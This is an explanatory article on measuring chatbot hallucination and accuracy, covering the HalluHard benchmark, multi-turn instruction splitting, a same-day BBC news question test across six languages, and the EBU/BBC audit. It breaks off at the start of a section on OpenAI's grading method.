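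The grader is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It failed a claim about a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because the chatbot had added sample questions for teachers that were not in the book, although a third automatic grader in the comparison, an OpenAI model with web search, accepted them as illustrations of Dweck's advice. It passed a claim about a trademark ruling on the name "Fish-Fri" that the human reviewer said went well beyond what the court had said. Mistakes like these partly cancel out in an average over hundreds of claims, but they make a gap of two or three points between chatbots weak evidence of a real difference.

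### What search removes and what it leaves

The tested models came out between August and December 2025, and the leading companies have since replaced theirs with newer ones. To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, which gave up to 1,500 claims per field for each model. In programming they used all 200. The table gives the hallucination rates the grader found for the two models that did best with search.

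| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

They were also the only models with published results for search. The grader could not open the links that Google's search service returned for Gemini, and the open models had no built-in search. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 61.9%, close to Opus. Smaller models did worse. GPT-5-nano, the smallest in OpenAI's range, averaged 85.1%.

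The averages combine figures for law, research and medicine, which count claims, with figures for programming, which count whole answers. Without programming, the averages with search are 30.6% for Opus and 45.7% for GPT-5.2-thinking, so the gap nearly doubles. These averages are more relevant to a reader who wants explanations with sources, while a programmer needs only the programming row, where GPT-5.2-thinking did much better.

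Search did not help in two cases. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate in law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus's rate in programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Both rises are small enough to be chance. GPT-5.2-thinking may have had less to gain in law, where its rate without search was already less than half its rate in research or medicine.

Search helped a great deal in research and medicine, but much more with one part of the problem than the other. Fan and colleagues published separate figures for false references in the research questions. Subtracting these from the overall rate gives the share of claims that cite a real paper that does not support them.

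| Research questions, % of claims | False reference | Real reference, unsupported content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |

With search, both models cited real papers more than nine times out of ten. But for GPT-5.2-thinking, the share of all claims that cited a real paper but weren't supported by it barely changed. This comparison slightly understates the improvement from search, because more claims now cited real papers. Among those claims, the share that went beyond what the paper said fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

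One cause is that the models could not open PDFs linked in their search results, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. The models could see that a paper existed, and perhaps read its abstract, but they still wrote about its details, which the grader could check by opening the file. Claude cited far more encyclopaedia pages, which it could read in full, while GPT cited research papers more often. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the gap between the two models. If so, part of Claude's lead came from citing sources that were easier to read. Encyclopaedia pages suit someone who wants a reliable explanation, but they are less useful to a researcher who needs the original paper.

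For answers without search, the suggested cause is how often a fact appears in the training text. A paper's title appears on many web pages, but most of its details appear only in the paper itself, so a model is more likely to have learned the title than the details. The same seems to be true of software. A function's name appears on many web pages, but a full description of its behavior may appear only in its documentation. In the programming answers, wrong function calls were more common than non-existent packages. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models make the most errors on facts that rarely appear in their training text.

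These rates don't describe ordinary chats, because the questions are deliberately hard and the instruction to cite a source for everything pushes a chatbot without search to quote papers from memory. On LongFact, an earlier test that asks for long answers about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models got about 1% of claims wrong without search. On questions like HalluHard's, however, readers should expect at least one bad claim in most answers. If 30% of claims are bad and the bad ones fall at random, an answer with five claims has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of containing at least one.

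### When a true claim counts as a hallucination

One of the chatbots cited a real physics journal article but gave its pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645, the range in the publisher's record. A human marker accepted the reference, but the grader rejected it. Under HalluHard's rules, a claim with a rejected reference counts as a hallucination even if the claim itself is accurate.

The headline rates are open to a serious objection, because the grader counts some errors as hallucinations that don't meet Fan and colleagues' own definition. They define a hallucination as output that neither the model's knowledge nor the documents it was given support. Suppose that a model has learned a true fact about survival analysis from a textbook but attributes it to the wrong paper. The grader counts this as a hallucination, even though the model's knowledge supports the fact and only the source is wrong.

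The researchers require the chatbot to name its sources because nobody can look up what a model has learned. An earlier test, HalluLens, used Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training text, but a model may have learned something from another document that disagrees with Wikipedia. When the chatbot names a source, people can check whether it exists and contains the statement. If it does, that is evidence that the model drew on it. If nobody can find the source, the chatbot has misattributed the statement, whether or not the statement is true.

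The argument is convincing for false references, since a made-up court case is an error even if the point of law beside it is correct. It is weaker for real references that lack the statement, because the model could have learned it elsewhere. These references are the larger group in the research questions. The grader also fails a claim if the source supports only part of it. HalluHard's rate is therefore best read as the share of cited claims that a careful reader would not find confirmed by the citation. That rate is what matters to a lawyer preparing a court filing, but it overstates the risk of a wrong answer, by an unknown amount, for a student who wants to understand survival analysis.

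The grading also undercounts unsupported details. In law, research and medicine, the grader checks only claims that have a citation, so a chatbot could add an unsupported detail in a separate, uncited sentence without lowering its score. The grading doesn't show why a claim failed, either. Fan and colleagues want to distinguish hallucinations from outdated training data, faulty reasoning and failures to find the right page, but a misread page and an invented detail receive the same mark.

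### Why errors rise from turn to turn, except in code

In law, research and medicine, the models' hallucination rates tended to rise over the three turns. Fan and colleagues argue that the models were building on their own earlier mistakes. To support this, they counted how many false references from the first answers to research questions reappeared in later answers.

| | False references in the first turn | Repeated later |
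|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20%) |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 (13%) |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 (9%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 (5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (4%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 (4%) |

These repeats can mislead users, because a paper that appears in two answers looks better established than one that appears once. But they are too few to explain the whole rise. For Opus, 246 of the 256 false references never reappeared. This count does not include false statements that a model may repeat without the reference.

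The follow-up questions may be another cause. The model that plays the user has instructions to be specific, and in law to ask about particular precedents and principles. A conversation can therefore open with a general question about evidence and, two turns later, reach a detail that few documents discuss. Later questions would then be harder even for a chatbot that had made no mistakes. Separating the two causes would take an experiment that gives the chatbot the same follow-up questions after someone has corrected its earlier answers. Mandya and colleagues did something similar in 2020 with an older system. It did worse when it worked from its own earlier answers instead of the correct ones, so earlier mistakes can by themselves make later answers worse.

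In programming conversations, by contrast, error rates fell with each turn. These conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to a single function, unusual case or slow query. A narrow repair needs fewer packages and functions, so the chatbot has fewer chances to invent one. This also fits the idea that the difficulty of the questions drives much of the pattern, since in both cases the error rate depends on what the user asks for.

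Failure rates also varied widely by programming language. GPT-5 without extended reasoning failed 28.7% of the time in Python, 47.3% in R, 62.0% in Elixir and 63.3% in Scala. Python is by far the most widely used of the four, so its packages and functions appear much more often in training text.

### Obscure items and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also tested when models make something up and when they admit ignorance. They wrote 350 short questions, some about real but little-known things and some about things that do not exist. One art question is about the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar that a commercial gallery has shown. Another is about which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* by Aisha K. Belmonte, but neither the work nor the artist is real. The questions about research papers cover the authorship, year, journal or identification number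 of real papers with fewer than 50 citations and of invented titles.

Models were more likely to abstain when the item in the question was invented, and more likely to give a wrong answer when it was real but obscure. This was true for both art and research. The questions on geography, history and science mixed obscure and invented items, so they cannot be used to confirm this pattern.

The likely explanation is that an invented title matches nothing in the training text, and the model can detect this. An obscure painting appears there a few times, enough for the model to recognize the name but not enough to supply the painting's size. A guess then has some chance of being right, and the usual way of scoring tests rewards guessing. Fan and colleagues call this a "dangerous middle zone".

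The result undermines the popular test of asking a chatbot about an invented book or person. A chatbot that correctly answers that it has no information about the invented book may still make up the plot of a real novel that sold 300 copies. A better test is to ask about something real and obscure that the user knows well, such as a local building or a former colleague's thesis.

Models abstained far more often on these short questions than in the long conversations. A model that has no information about a painting's dimensions has little to write when asked for them. In a long explanation, a model has information about most of the subject and can easily include an uncertain detail among the rest.

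### Whether more reasoning helps

Many current models can produce long intermediate text, usually called reasoning or thinking, before they answer. Users and developers can often set how much. On the legal questions, without search, this setting had a large effect on one model and almost none on the other.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2: hallucinated claims | GPT-5.2: different sources cited | Opus 4.5: hallucinated claims | Opus 4.5: different sources cited |
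|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 647 | not tested | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 798 | 46.2% | 734 |
| Medium | 33.5% | 882 | 44.7% | 895 |
| High | 25.7% | 920 | 44.8% | 1,073 |

GPT-5.2 did much better with some reasoning than with none, but it did worse at the medium setting than at the low one. Opus gave more citations with the extra effort but did not otherwise improve. Reasoning also helped GPT-5.2 more in law than it did overall. Across all four fields, the medium setting lowered its rate of faulty answers only from 58.8% to 53.8%, and in medicine the rate rose slightly, from 72.7% to 74.0%. In Python, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both produced more faulty answers with reasoning than without. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one, with rates of 76.8% and 75.8% respectively.

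Fan and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes answers longer and more detailed, which creates more chances for error. Length alone cannot explain the results in law, because the grader checks at most five claims per answer. For the explanation to hold there, the added claims would have to be more likely to be wrong than the rest, which is plausible if they are the fine details.

On the short questions about obscure and invented items, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning than without it, especially when the items were obscure. The DeepSeek models tended to abstain less often with reasoning. Reasoning seems to help some models abstain when they lack the knowledge to answer, depending on how their developers trained them.

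### When the user supplies the details one at a time

HalluHard's simulated user asks complete questions, but real users often leave something out and mention it in a later message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects a model's answers.

One study took instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces, given over several messages. In one school maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other messages add that he is preparing to fight his sister, makes 20 an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. If the melting comes last, a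 model that answers one message too early will get three hours and must then discard that answer.

A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. Each turn, it revealed at most one piece of the instruction in its own words, choosing the piece that best fitted the conversation, such as one the chatbot had asked for. Nobody told the chatbot that more information was coming. The software marked each full answer the chatbot gave, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out. A chatbot could therefore make several attempts at a split instruction but only one at a full instruction, which should have favoured the split version.

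Rewording an instruction to split it into pieces can lose part of its meaning, so the researchers also ran a control condition in which they gave the chatbot all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. If a model does well with the original instruction and with the list but poorly in the conversation, the conversation itself is causing the problem.

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six tasks that included writing Python functions and database queries. Every model did worse when it received the instruction in pieces over several turns, even in two-turn conversations. The paper reports the average drop as 39% in its summary and 35% in a caption, and elsewhere describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 points, or 28% of the original score. Part of the difference may come from averaging each model's percentage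 loss, which gives great weight to weak models because a fall from 40 to 20 counts as 50%. The fall from 90% to 65% is easier to interpret.

An average does not show whether a model has become worse at the task or merely more erratic. To distinguish these, the researchers compared a model's best and worst results in repeated runs:

aptitude = score in the best runs

unreliability = score in the best runs − score in the worst runs

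A hypothetical model scores 95 in its best runs and 85 in its worst when it gets the full instruction, so its aptitude is 95 and its unreliability is 10. When it gets the instruction in pieces, it scores 90 and 40, so its aptitude falls by only 5 points but its unreliability rises to 50. A user who got a good run would notice almost no change, but another user with the same request could get a useless answer.

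In the real results, too, aptitude fell slightly and unreliability rose a lot. With full instructions, the more capable models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also more reliable. With split instructions they lost that advantage, and all 15 models were very unreliable.

HalluHard's published rates don't include such a measure of spread. Fan and colleagues did vary the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Without search, Opus 4.5's average rate was 60.0% at a temperature of zero and 59.6% at one. But individual conversations can turn out quite differently even when the average stays the same, so these averages are little help in predicting what one user will get on one occasion.

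Laban and colleagues found several causes. Models wrote overlong replies, proposed complete solutions too soon, filled the gaps with wrong assumptions, and then relied too heavily on those early attempts. This reliance on early attempts resembles the repeated references in HalluHard, where a mistake from the first answer returned in later ones.

The 39% should not be added to any hallucination rate, because most of the tasks are not factual questions. The messages contain everything needed to work out Jay's snowballs, and for a database query the chatbot also gets a description of the database. A failure therefore means that the model combined the information badly, not that it lacked a fact. The finding still matters for factual questions whose answer depends on the user's circumstances. For example, a customer gives a split instruction by asking how long the shop accepts returns and only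 later mentioning that the item was on sale. A chatbot that has already said "30 days" may stick to that answer.

The user in these tests was simulated, so the drop in real conversations could be larger or smaller. The researchers inspected several hundred conversations and found that the simulation's errors had put the chatbot at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of them. They expect real conversations to go worse, because real users wander off the subject and sometimes never supply a missing detail. But a real user may also notice a wrong answer and say so, whereas the simulated user only passed on the next piece of the instruction. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may show a smaller drop. A user whose details have accumulated over several messages can most easily guard against the problem by putting them all into one new message, since the same models averaged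 90% when they had the whole instruction from the start.

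## Questions about the day's news: a fourteen-day test of six chatbots

To answer a question about the day's news, a chatbot has to find the right report among many similar ones and then pick out the right detail. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's yearly survey used AI chatbots for news, up three percentage points from 2025. Among people under 35, the share was 16%.

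Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how often chatbots correctly answer questions about same-day news. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they put 2,100 such questions to six chatbots with search switched on and collected 12,600 answers in six languages.

### Building questions from the same day's articles

Each day the researchers collected the top fifteen articles from each of six BBC News services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for these services, so the articles are not translations from English. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 five-option questions for each service, in that service's language.

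Each question asked for one detail that a reader of the article would know, such as a figure, a name, a place or who said something. One question, after a shooting in British Columbia, asked for the province's rate of gun licences in 2023. The correct option was about 6,240 per 100,000 people. Two of the wrong options, 7.7% of adults and 2.2 million licences, resemble figures for all of Canada.

Gemini's instructions called for wrong options such as a figure for a larger or smaller group, a nearby number, a statement credited to the wrong person, or the reverse of what happened. If a chatbot had found a similar but different article, the wrong figure it took from that article would therefore often be among the options. The right answer rotated through positions A to E, so favouring one letter gave a chatbot no advantage.

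Each question stated the day's date, and all six chatbots received it at about the same time. They could use any source, not only the BBC. The researchers queried them through the companies' programming interfaces, which may behave a little differently from the apps that most people use.

### Accuracy by chatbot and language

The table gives the percentage of questions that each chatbot answered correctly.

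| | English | French | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
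| GPT-4o-mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 88.1 |

Gemini 3 Flash made about one mistake in 22 questions, and GPT-5 about one in seven. On RealTimeQA, an older test built from weekly English-language news quizzes, the best systems scored roughly 60% in 2022 and a little over 80% in 2024. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but chatbots have become much better at answering questions about recent news.

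GPT-5, which placed fifth, was already an older model, as OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 two months before the test. The researchers included GPT-4o-mini only as a smaller, older reference point. All six models now have successors.

### Why the wrong answers were wrong

The chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers. Three language models sorted them into eight categories by majority vote.

| What the chatbot did | Wrong answers | Share |
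|---|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 581 | 38.8% |
| Answered from a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| Found the right information but gave a malformed answer | 137 | 9.2% |
| Preferred its own reasoning to what it had found | 123 | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 67 | 4.5% |
| Misread the right source | 49 | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or gave outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |
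| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

When a search found too little, the chatbot still had to choose an answer, because the questions had no "I don't know" option. One question asked when a town councillor learned that his wife, who had been caught up in a school shooting, was safe. The BBC reported that it was after 17:00. Gemini 3 Pro found that the lockdown began at 13:20 and lasted more than two hours, so it estimated about 15:30 and chose that. On a question about flooding in the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir, GPT-5 found reports that the authorities had evacuated 50,000 people. That figure was not among the options, and GPT-5 chose 10,000. The BBC's figure was about 180,000.

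The second category contains what Suzgun and colleagues call "smart wrong" answers, in which a chatbot correctly reports a source that answers a slightly different question. It might give a country's crude oil imports when the question is about all imports, or the number of men in a cricket competition when the question is about men and women. A source supports these answers, so they are not hallucinations in the usual sense.

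Some of the answers marked wrong may not be errors. The answer key follows the BBC article even when other sources disagree. The BBC wrote that the television drama *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers. Grok 4 calculated an average of 4.95 million from Wikipedia's figures for each season and chose five million. This counts as wrong, although Grok's estimate was at least as careful as the BBC's round figure. For US tariff revenue in 2025, Gemini 3 Pro found figures of $240 billion, $264 billion, $287 billion and $320 billion. It chose $320 billion, but the BBC had used $240 billion. A user who asked either question without the BBC in mind would have no reason to prefer the BBC's number.

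In the third category, the chatbot usually had the right answer. When asked which department houses India's foreign intelligence agency, GPT-5 wrote that it was the Cabinet Secretariat and that option D matched, but submitted A. A person reading the whole reply would probably have learned the right answer.

The sorting is approximate, since all three models assigned the same category to only 54.5% of the wrong answers. For 141 wrong answers, each model chose a different category, and a fixed order of priority determined which one was used. The combined share of the first two categories, 71.5%, is more reliable than the split between them, because a chatbot that cites a related article has also failed to find the right one.

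Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is retrieval, not reasoning. They acknowledge, however, that a failed search can be due to the model as much as the search engine, because the model usually writes the query and selects which result to use. The share of misread sources was small partly because the chatbots in this test had to extract only one fact per question. Fan and colleagues, whose chatbots wrote long explanations, found many unsupported details alongside real references.

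### From a Hindi question to an English figure

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. The five chatbots other than GPT-4o-mini got about 16% of the Hindi questions wrong, compared with 5 to 8% in the other languages, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers.

On 9 February, for example, the chatbots were asked in Hindi what percentage of the world's working merchant sailors are Indian. The options were 5, 7, 10, 12 and 15%. The BBC Hindi article gave the figure as 7%. GPT-5 did not find that article or any other with the same figure, and instead used an English-language shipping industry portal, which gave the commonly quoted figure of 10 to 12%. It replied in Hindi that Indians make up about ten percent, and incorrectly chose 10%. Because 10 and 12% were both options, the question contained no sign that the portal's figure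 differed from the BBC's.

GPT-5 answered the question asked and accurately reported the portal's figure. The answer was in fluent Hindi, with little to show the reader that it drew on a different body of sources. The 10% figure may not be false, since the two figures may be based on different ways of counting sailors or on different dates.

For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site. But English Wikipedia received only 3.1% of those citations, and it was also among the most-cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish, where accuracy was around 90%. Reliance on English sources is therefore unlikely to fully explain the lower accuracy in Hindi. Search engines may also index Hindi pages less well, or handle the various spellings of Indian names badly. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, and the chatbots did worse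 on these topics in every language, but Hindi still trailed the other languages when the researchers compared only education stories.

The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, and search engines adjust results to the user's location. Someone in Delhi might get more Hindi pages and better answers.

### The same questions without search

To measure how much search contributed, the researchers switched it off and repeated the English questions. Excluding GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 points, from between 89 and 97% to between 51 and 61%. Grok 4 lost the most accuracy, going from fewer than one mistake in each day's 25 questions to about twelve.

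A score above 50% may seem high for news that the models could not have seen. Blind guessing among five options accounts for some of it. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/5

A score of 51% then corresponds to answering about 39% of the questions correctly without guessing, and 61% to about 51%. Many questions came from a news story but were about something older. One came from a report on a murder-for-hire case but was about the place of India's intelligence agency in the government, which was not new. A model that has learned a story's background can also make an informed guess about a new development in it.

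Search helped least in Hindi, where GPT-5 gained only about 15 points, compared with 31 in English. Subtracting these gains from its scores with search leaves about 60% in Hindi and 58% in English. Without search, then, GPT-5 did no worse in Hindi than in English, which is the best evidence that the language gap comes from retrieval and not from a poor grasp of Hindi.

### When one detail in the question is false

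People often misremember the news, so the researchers also tested questions with a false premise. Over four days, they used Gemini 3 Flash to write questions based on real US and Canadian stories, with one detail changed in each, such as who did something or when. Each question had a sixth option, such as "None of the above" or "Insufficient information to answer". Four chatbots each answered 100 of these questions.

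One question asked for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr., on the false premise that he had died at 84. Jackson Jr. is alive. His father, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, had died at that age, and was born Jesse Louis Burns. GPT-5 consulted pages about the son, replied that his birth name was Jesse Louis Jackson Jr., and chose "Jesse Louis Jackson". The intended answer was "None of the above".

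The four chatbots scored between 88 and 96% on ordinary questions from the same service, but between 19 and 70% on questions that contained one false detail.

| | Flagged the false detail | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The main reason for the fall is that a false detail in a question affects the search as well as the answer. A chatbot that accepts the user's version of events looks for pages that fit it, and often finds some. GPT-5, for example, found accurate pages about the wrong Jesse Jackson. Some wrong answer options also matched details in the news article. One question asked what percentage of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government, the White House had started or completed, "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article gave 53%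 but credited the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that found the number and ignored the name would wrongly choose 53%.

Gemini 3 Pro was the best at noticing false details, but Grok 4 was the most accurate. Gemini must have chosen a wrong option at least 25 times despite flagging the false detail, and Claude at least 32 times. Grok must have chosen the right option at least 11 times without flagging anything. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that noticing a false detail and finding the right answer are partly separate abilities. They say Grok often searched well enough to reach the right option without mentioning the error, while Claude often spotted the error but failed to find the correct facts or picked a wrong option anyway.

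The answer key may contribute to this result. Suppose a chatbot noticed the mix-up between father and son, said so, and answered "Jesse Louis Burns". Most users would want this kind of reply, and *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* recommends it. But "Jesse Louis Burns" was one of the options, and the key marks it wrong. If many answers were like this, the accuracy figures understate how useful the chatbots that are good at detecting false details would be. For a reader, the share of false details that a chatbot flags is probably more useful than its accuracy figure, because a warning helps even when the answer after it is wrong.

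Chatbots did much better in a later test. In August 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tried six chatbots and four search engines on 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. In one question, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that every chatbot caught the falsehood.

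Newer models may explain part of the difference, but the kind of falsehood probably matters more. When a false story spreads widely, journalists write articles refuting it, and a search can find them. Nobody has written an article explaining that the Heritage Foundation was not the source of the 53%, so a chatbot can catch that error only by comparing the question's details with the original report.

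### How far the scores apply to ordinary use

Few people give a chatbot five options to choose from. In the question about gun licences, GPT-5 divided the number of licences by an old population figure, got about 6,050 per 100,000 people, and chose the nearest option, 6,240. Without the options, it would presumably have given its own figure.

On 6 April 2026 the researchers measured this effect by asking one day's questions both with and without answer options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three model graders marked the free answers. The drop was about 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o-mini, and the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same. All three graders agreed on 94.7% of the answers. Their instructions were to mark "I could not find" as incorrect, so the drop includes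 some abstentions as well as wrong answers.

Gemini 3 Flash lost about 11 points in April. Subtracting the same amount from its February score of 95.6% would leave roughly 84%, or about one wrong or missing answer in six. The lower figure is a better guide for someone who wants an exact detail from the day's news, though it rests on a single day.

Questions based on a small local newspaper would probably be harder than questions based on the BBC, because search engines index the BBC well and other outlets often repeat its facts. But the BBC also tells AI companies not to collect its web pages with automated programs. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Claude almost never did. According to Stanford HAI, this difference almost certainly reflects which chatbots follow the BBC's restrictions as much as which search well. Claude still got 95.7% of the English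 questions right without citing the BBC once, so the facts were usually available elsewhere. Some of Grok's lead in other languages may still come from reading the original articles.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions from the BBC's text and also scored highest. Every chatbot got the same questions, but Gemini 3 Flash may interpret questions more easily in its own phrasing. Its lead over Grok was only 0.6 points, too small to show that it is the better of the two.

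### Why the EBU and the BBC found far more failures

A larger group of human markers found much worse results in 2025. Between 24 May and 10 June, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries to put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 271 journalists then marked 2,709 free-text answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

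The journalists checked each answer for errors in facts and quotations, problems with sources, failure to separate opinion from fact, added opinions, and missing context. They rated each kind of problem as absent, minor ("some issues") or significant. An accuracy problem was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. An answer with a significant problem of any kind counted towards the headline rate.

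| Answers with a significant problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
| Sources | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |

Outdated answers were among the most common factual errors. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same reply. Other answers misled by omission. ChatGPT said that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, but scientists had studied only 29 of the 219 in detail, so the meaningful figure was 25 out of 29. Gemini rejected a true premise. Asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it called the idea a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of science fiction. Two astronauts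 had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

The 45% failure rate is much higher than the 5 to 15% for most chatbots in the February test, mostly because the marking schemes differ.

| | Suzgun and colleagues | EBU and BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Form of answer | One of five options | Free text |
| Marker | Software that compares letters | Journalists |
| Wrong fact | Fail | Fail if it could mislead |
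| Source that does not support the answer | No effect | Fail if serious |
| Missing context | No effect | Fail if serious |
| Opinion presented as fact | No effect | Fail if serious |

ChatGPT supported its outdated answer about the pope with a link to the Wikipedia page of Yle, the Finnish broadcaster. If it had correctly named Leo XIV and given the same link, it would have passed the first test and probably failed the second.

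On factual accuracy alone, however, which is the most comparable measure, the newer test has the higher failure rate. In Suzgun and colleagues' April check, which used free answers as the EBU's test did, the chatbots failed on 29 to 30% of questions. The EBU's markers found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers, or about 17% without the separate check on quotations. The April questions asked for exact details from that day's articles, while the EBU's were mostly broader and its markers tolerated small slips. If minor inaccuracies count as well, the EBU's published totals give a rate of about 48%.

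Gemini also raised the EBU's average. It had significant problems in 76% of answers, against 30 to 37% for the other three, and almost all of the difference came from problems with sources. Gemini had the fewest significant problems with factual accuracy, excluding quotations, in 14% of answers. The wording of the questions may partly explain the sourcing problems. Each question began by asking the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material, and Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to CBC News" without linking to anything from CBC. People who don't name a preferred source might see this less often.

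Human marking has its own weaknesses. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters, and the EBU says this was probably partly because journalists applied the scale differently. The journalists were also judging how chatbots used their own employers' work. On the other hand, the broadcasters lifted their blocks on AI crawlers during the test, so the chatbots had better access to their articles than usual.

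The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. Some of the improvement may come from easier questions, because the second round's questions had to be set further in advance and so covered fewer fast-moving stories.

The EBU does not appear to have repeated the study in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still gives the 2025 figures. All four free products have changed since the 2025 study, so its 45% figure is a poor estimate of how often today's chatbots fail.

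Newer work still shows a gap between broad and narrow marking. In May 2026 the company Forum AI published a study of more than 3,100 news questions put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The broad rate depends heavily on what the markers regard as bias or a poor source, but broad marking can reveal faults that a multiple-choice test cannot. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got the facts right but lent credibility to conspiracy theories through poor context and judgement.

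## Real ChatGPT conversations: how OpenAI finds and counts errors

Most researchers have to write test questions or collect them from exams, news stories and search logs. OpenAI also has the questions people ask ChatGPT. It publishes its findings in system cards, documents that describe how it tested each new model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains the basic method. OpenAI chose prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had its models answer them with web search available. A grading model, also with web search, identified the factual claims in each answer, checked them, and marked errors as minor or major. OpenAI calls the share of claims with a minor or major error the "hallucination rate", so the term here includes outdated answers and misread web pages as well as unsupported details.

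These are the results that OpenAI published in August 2025:

| | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
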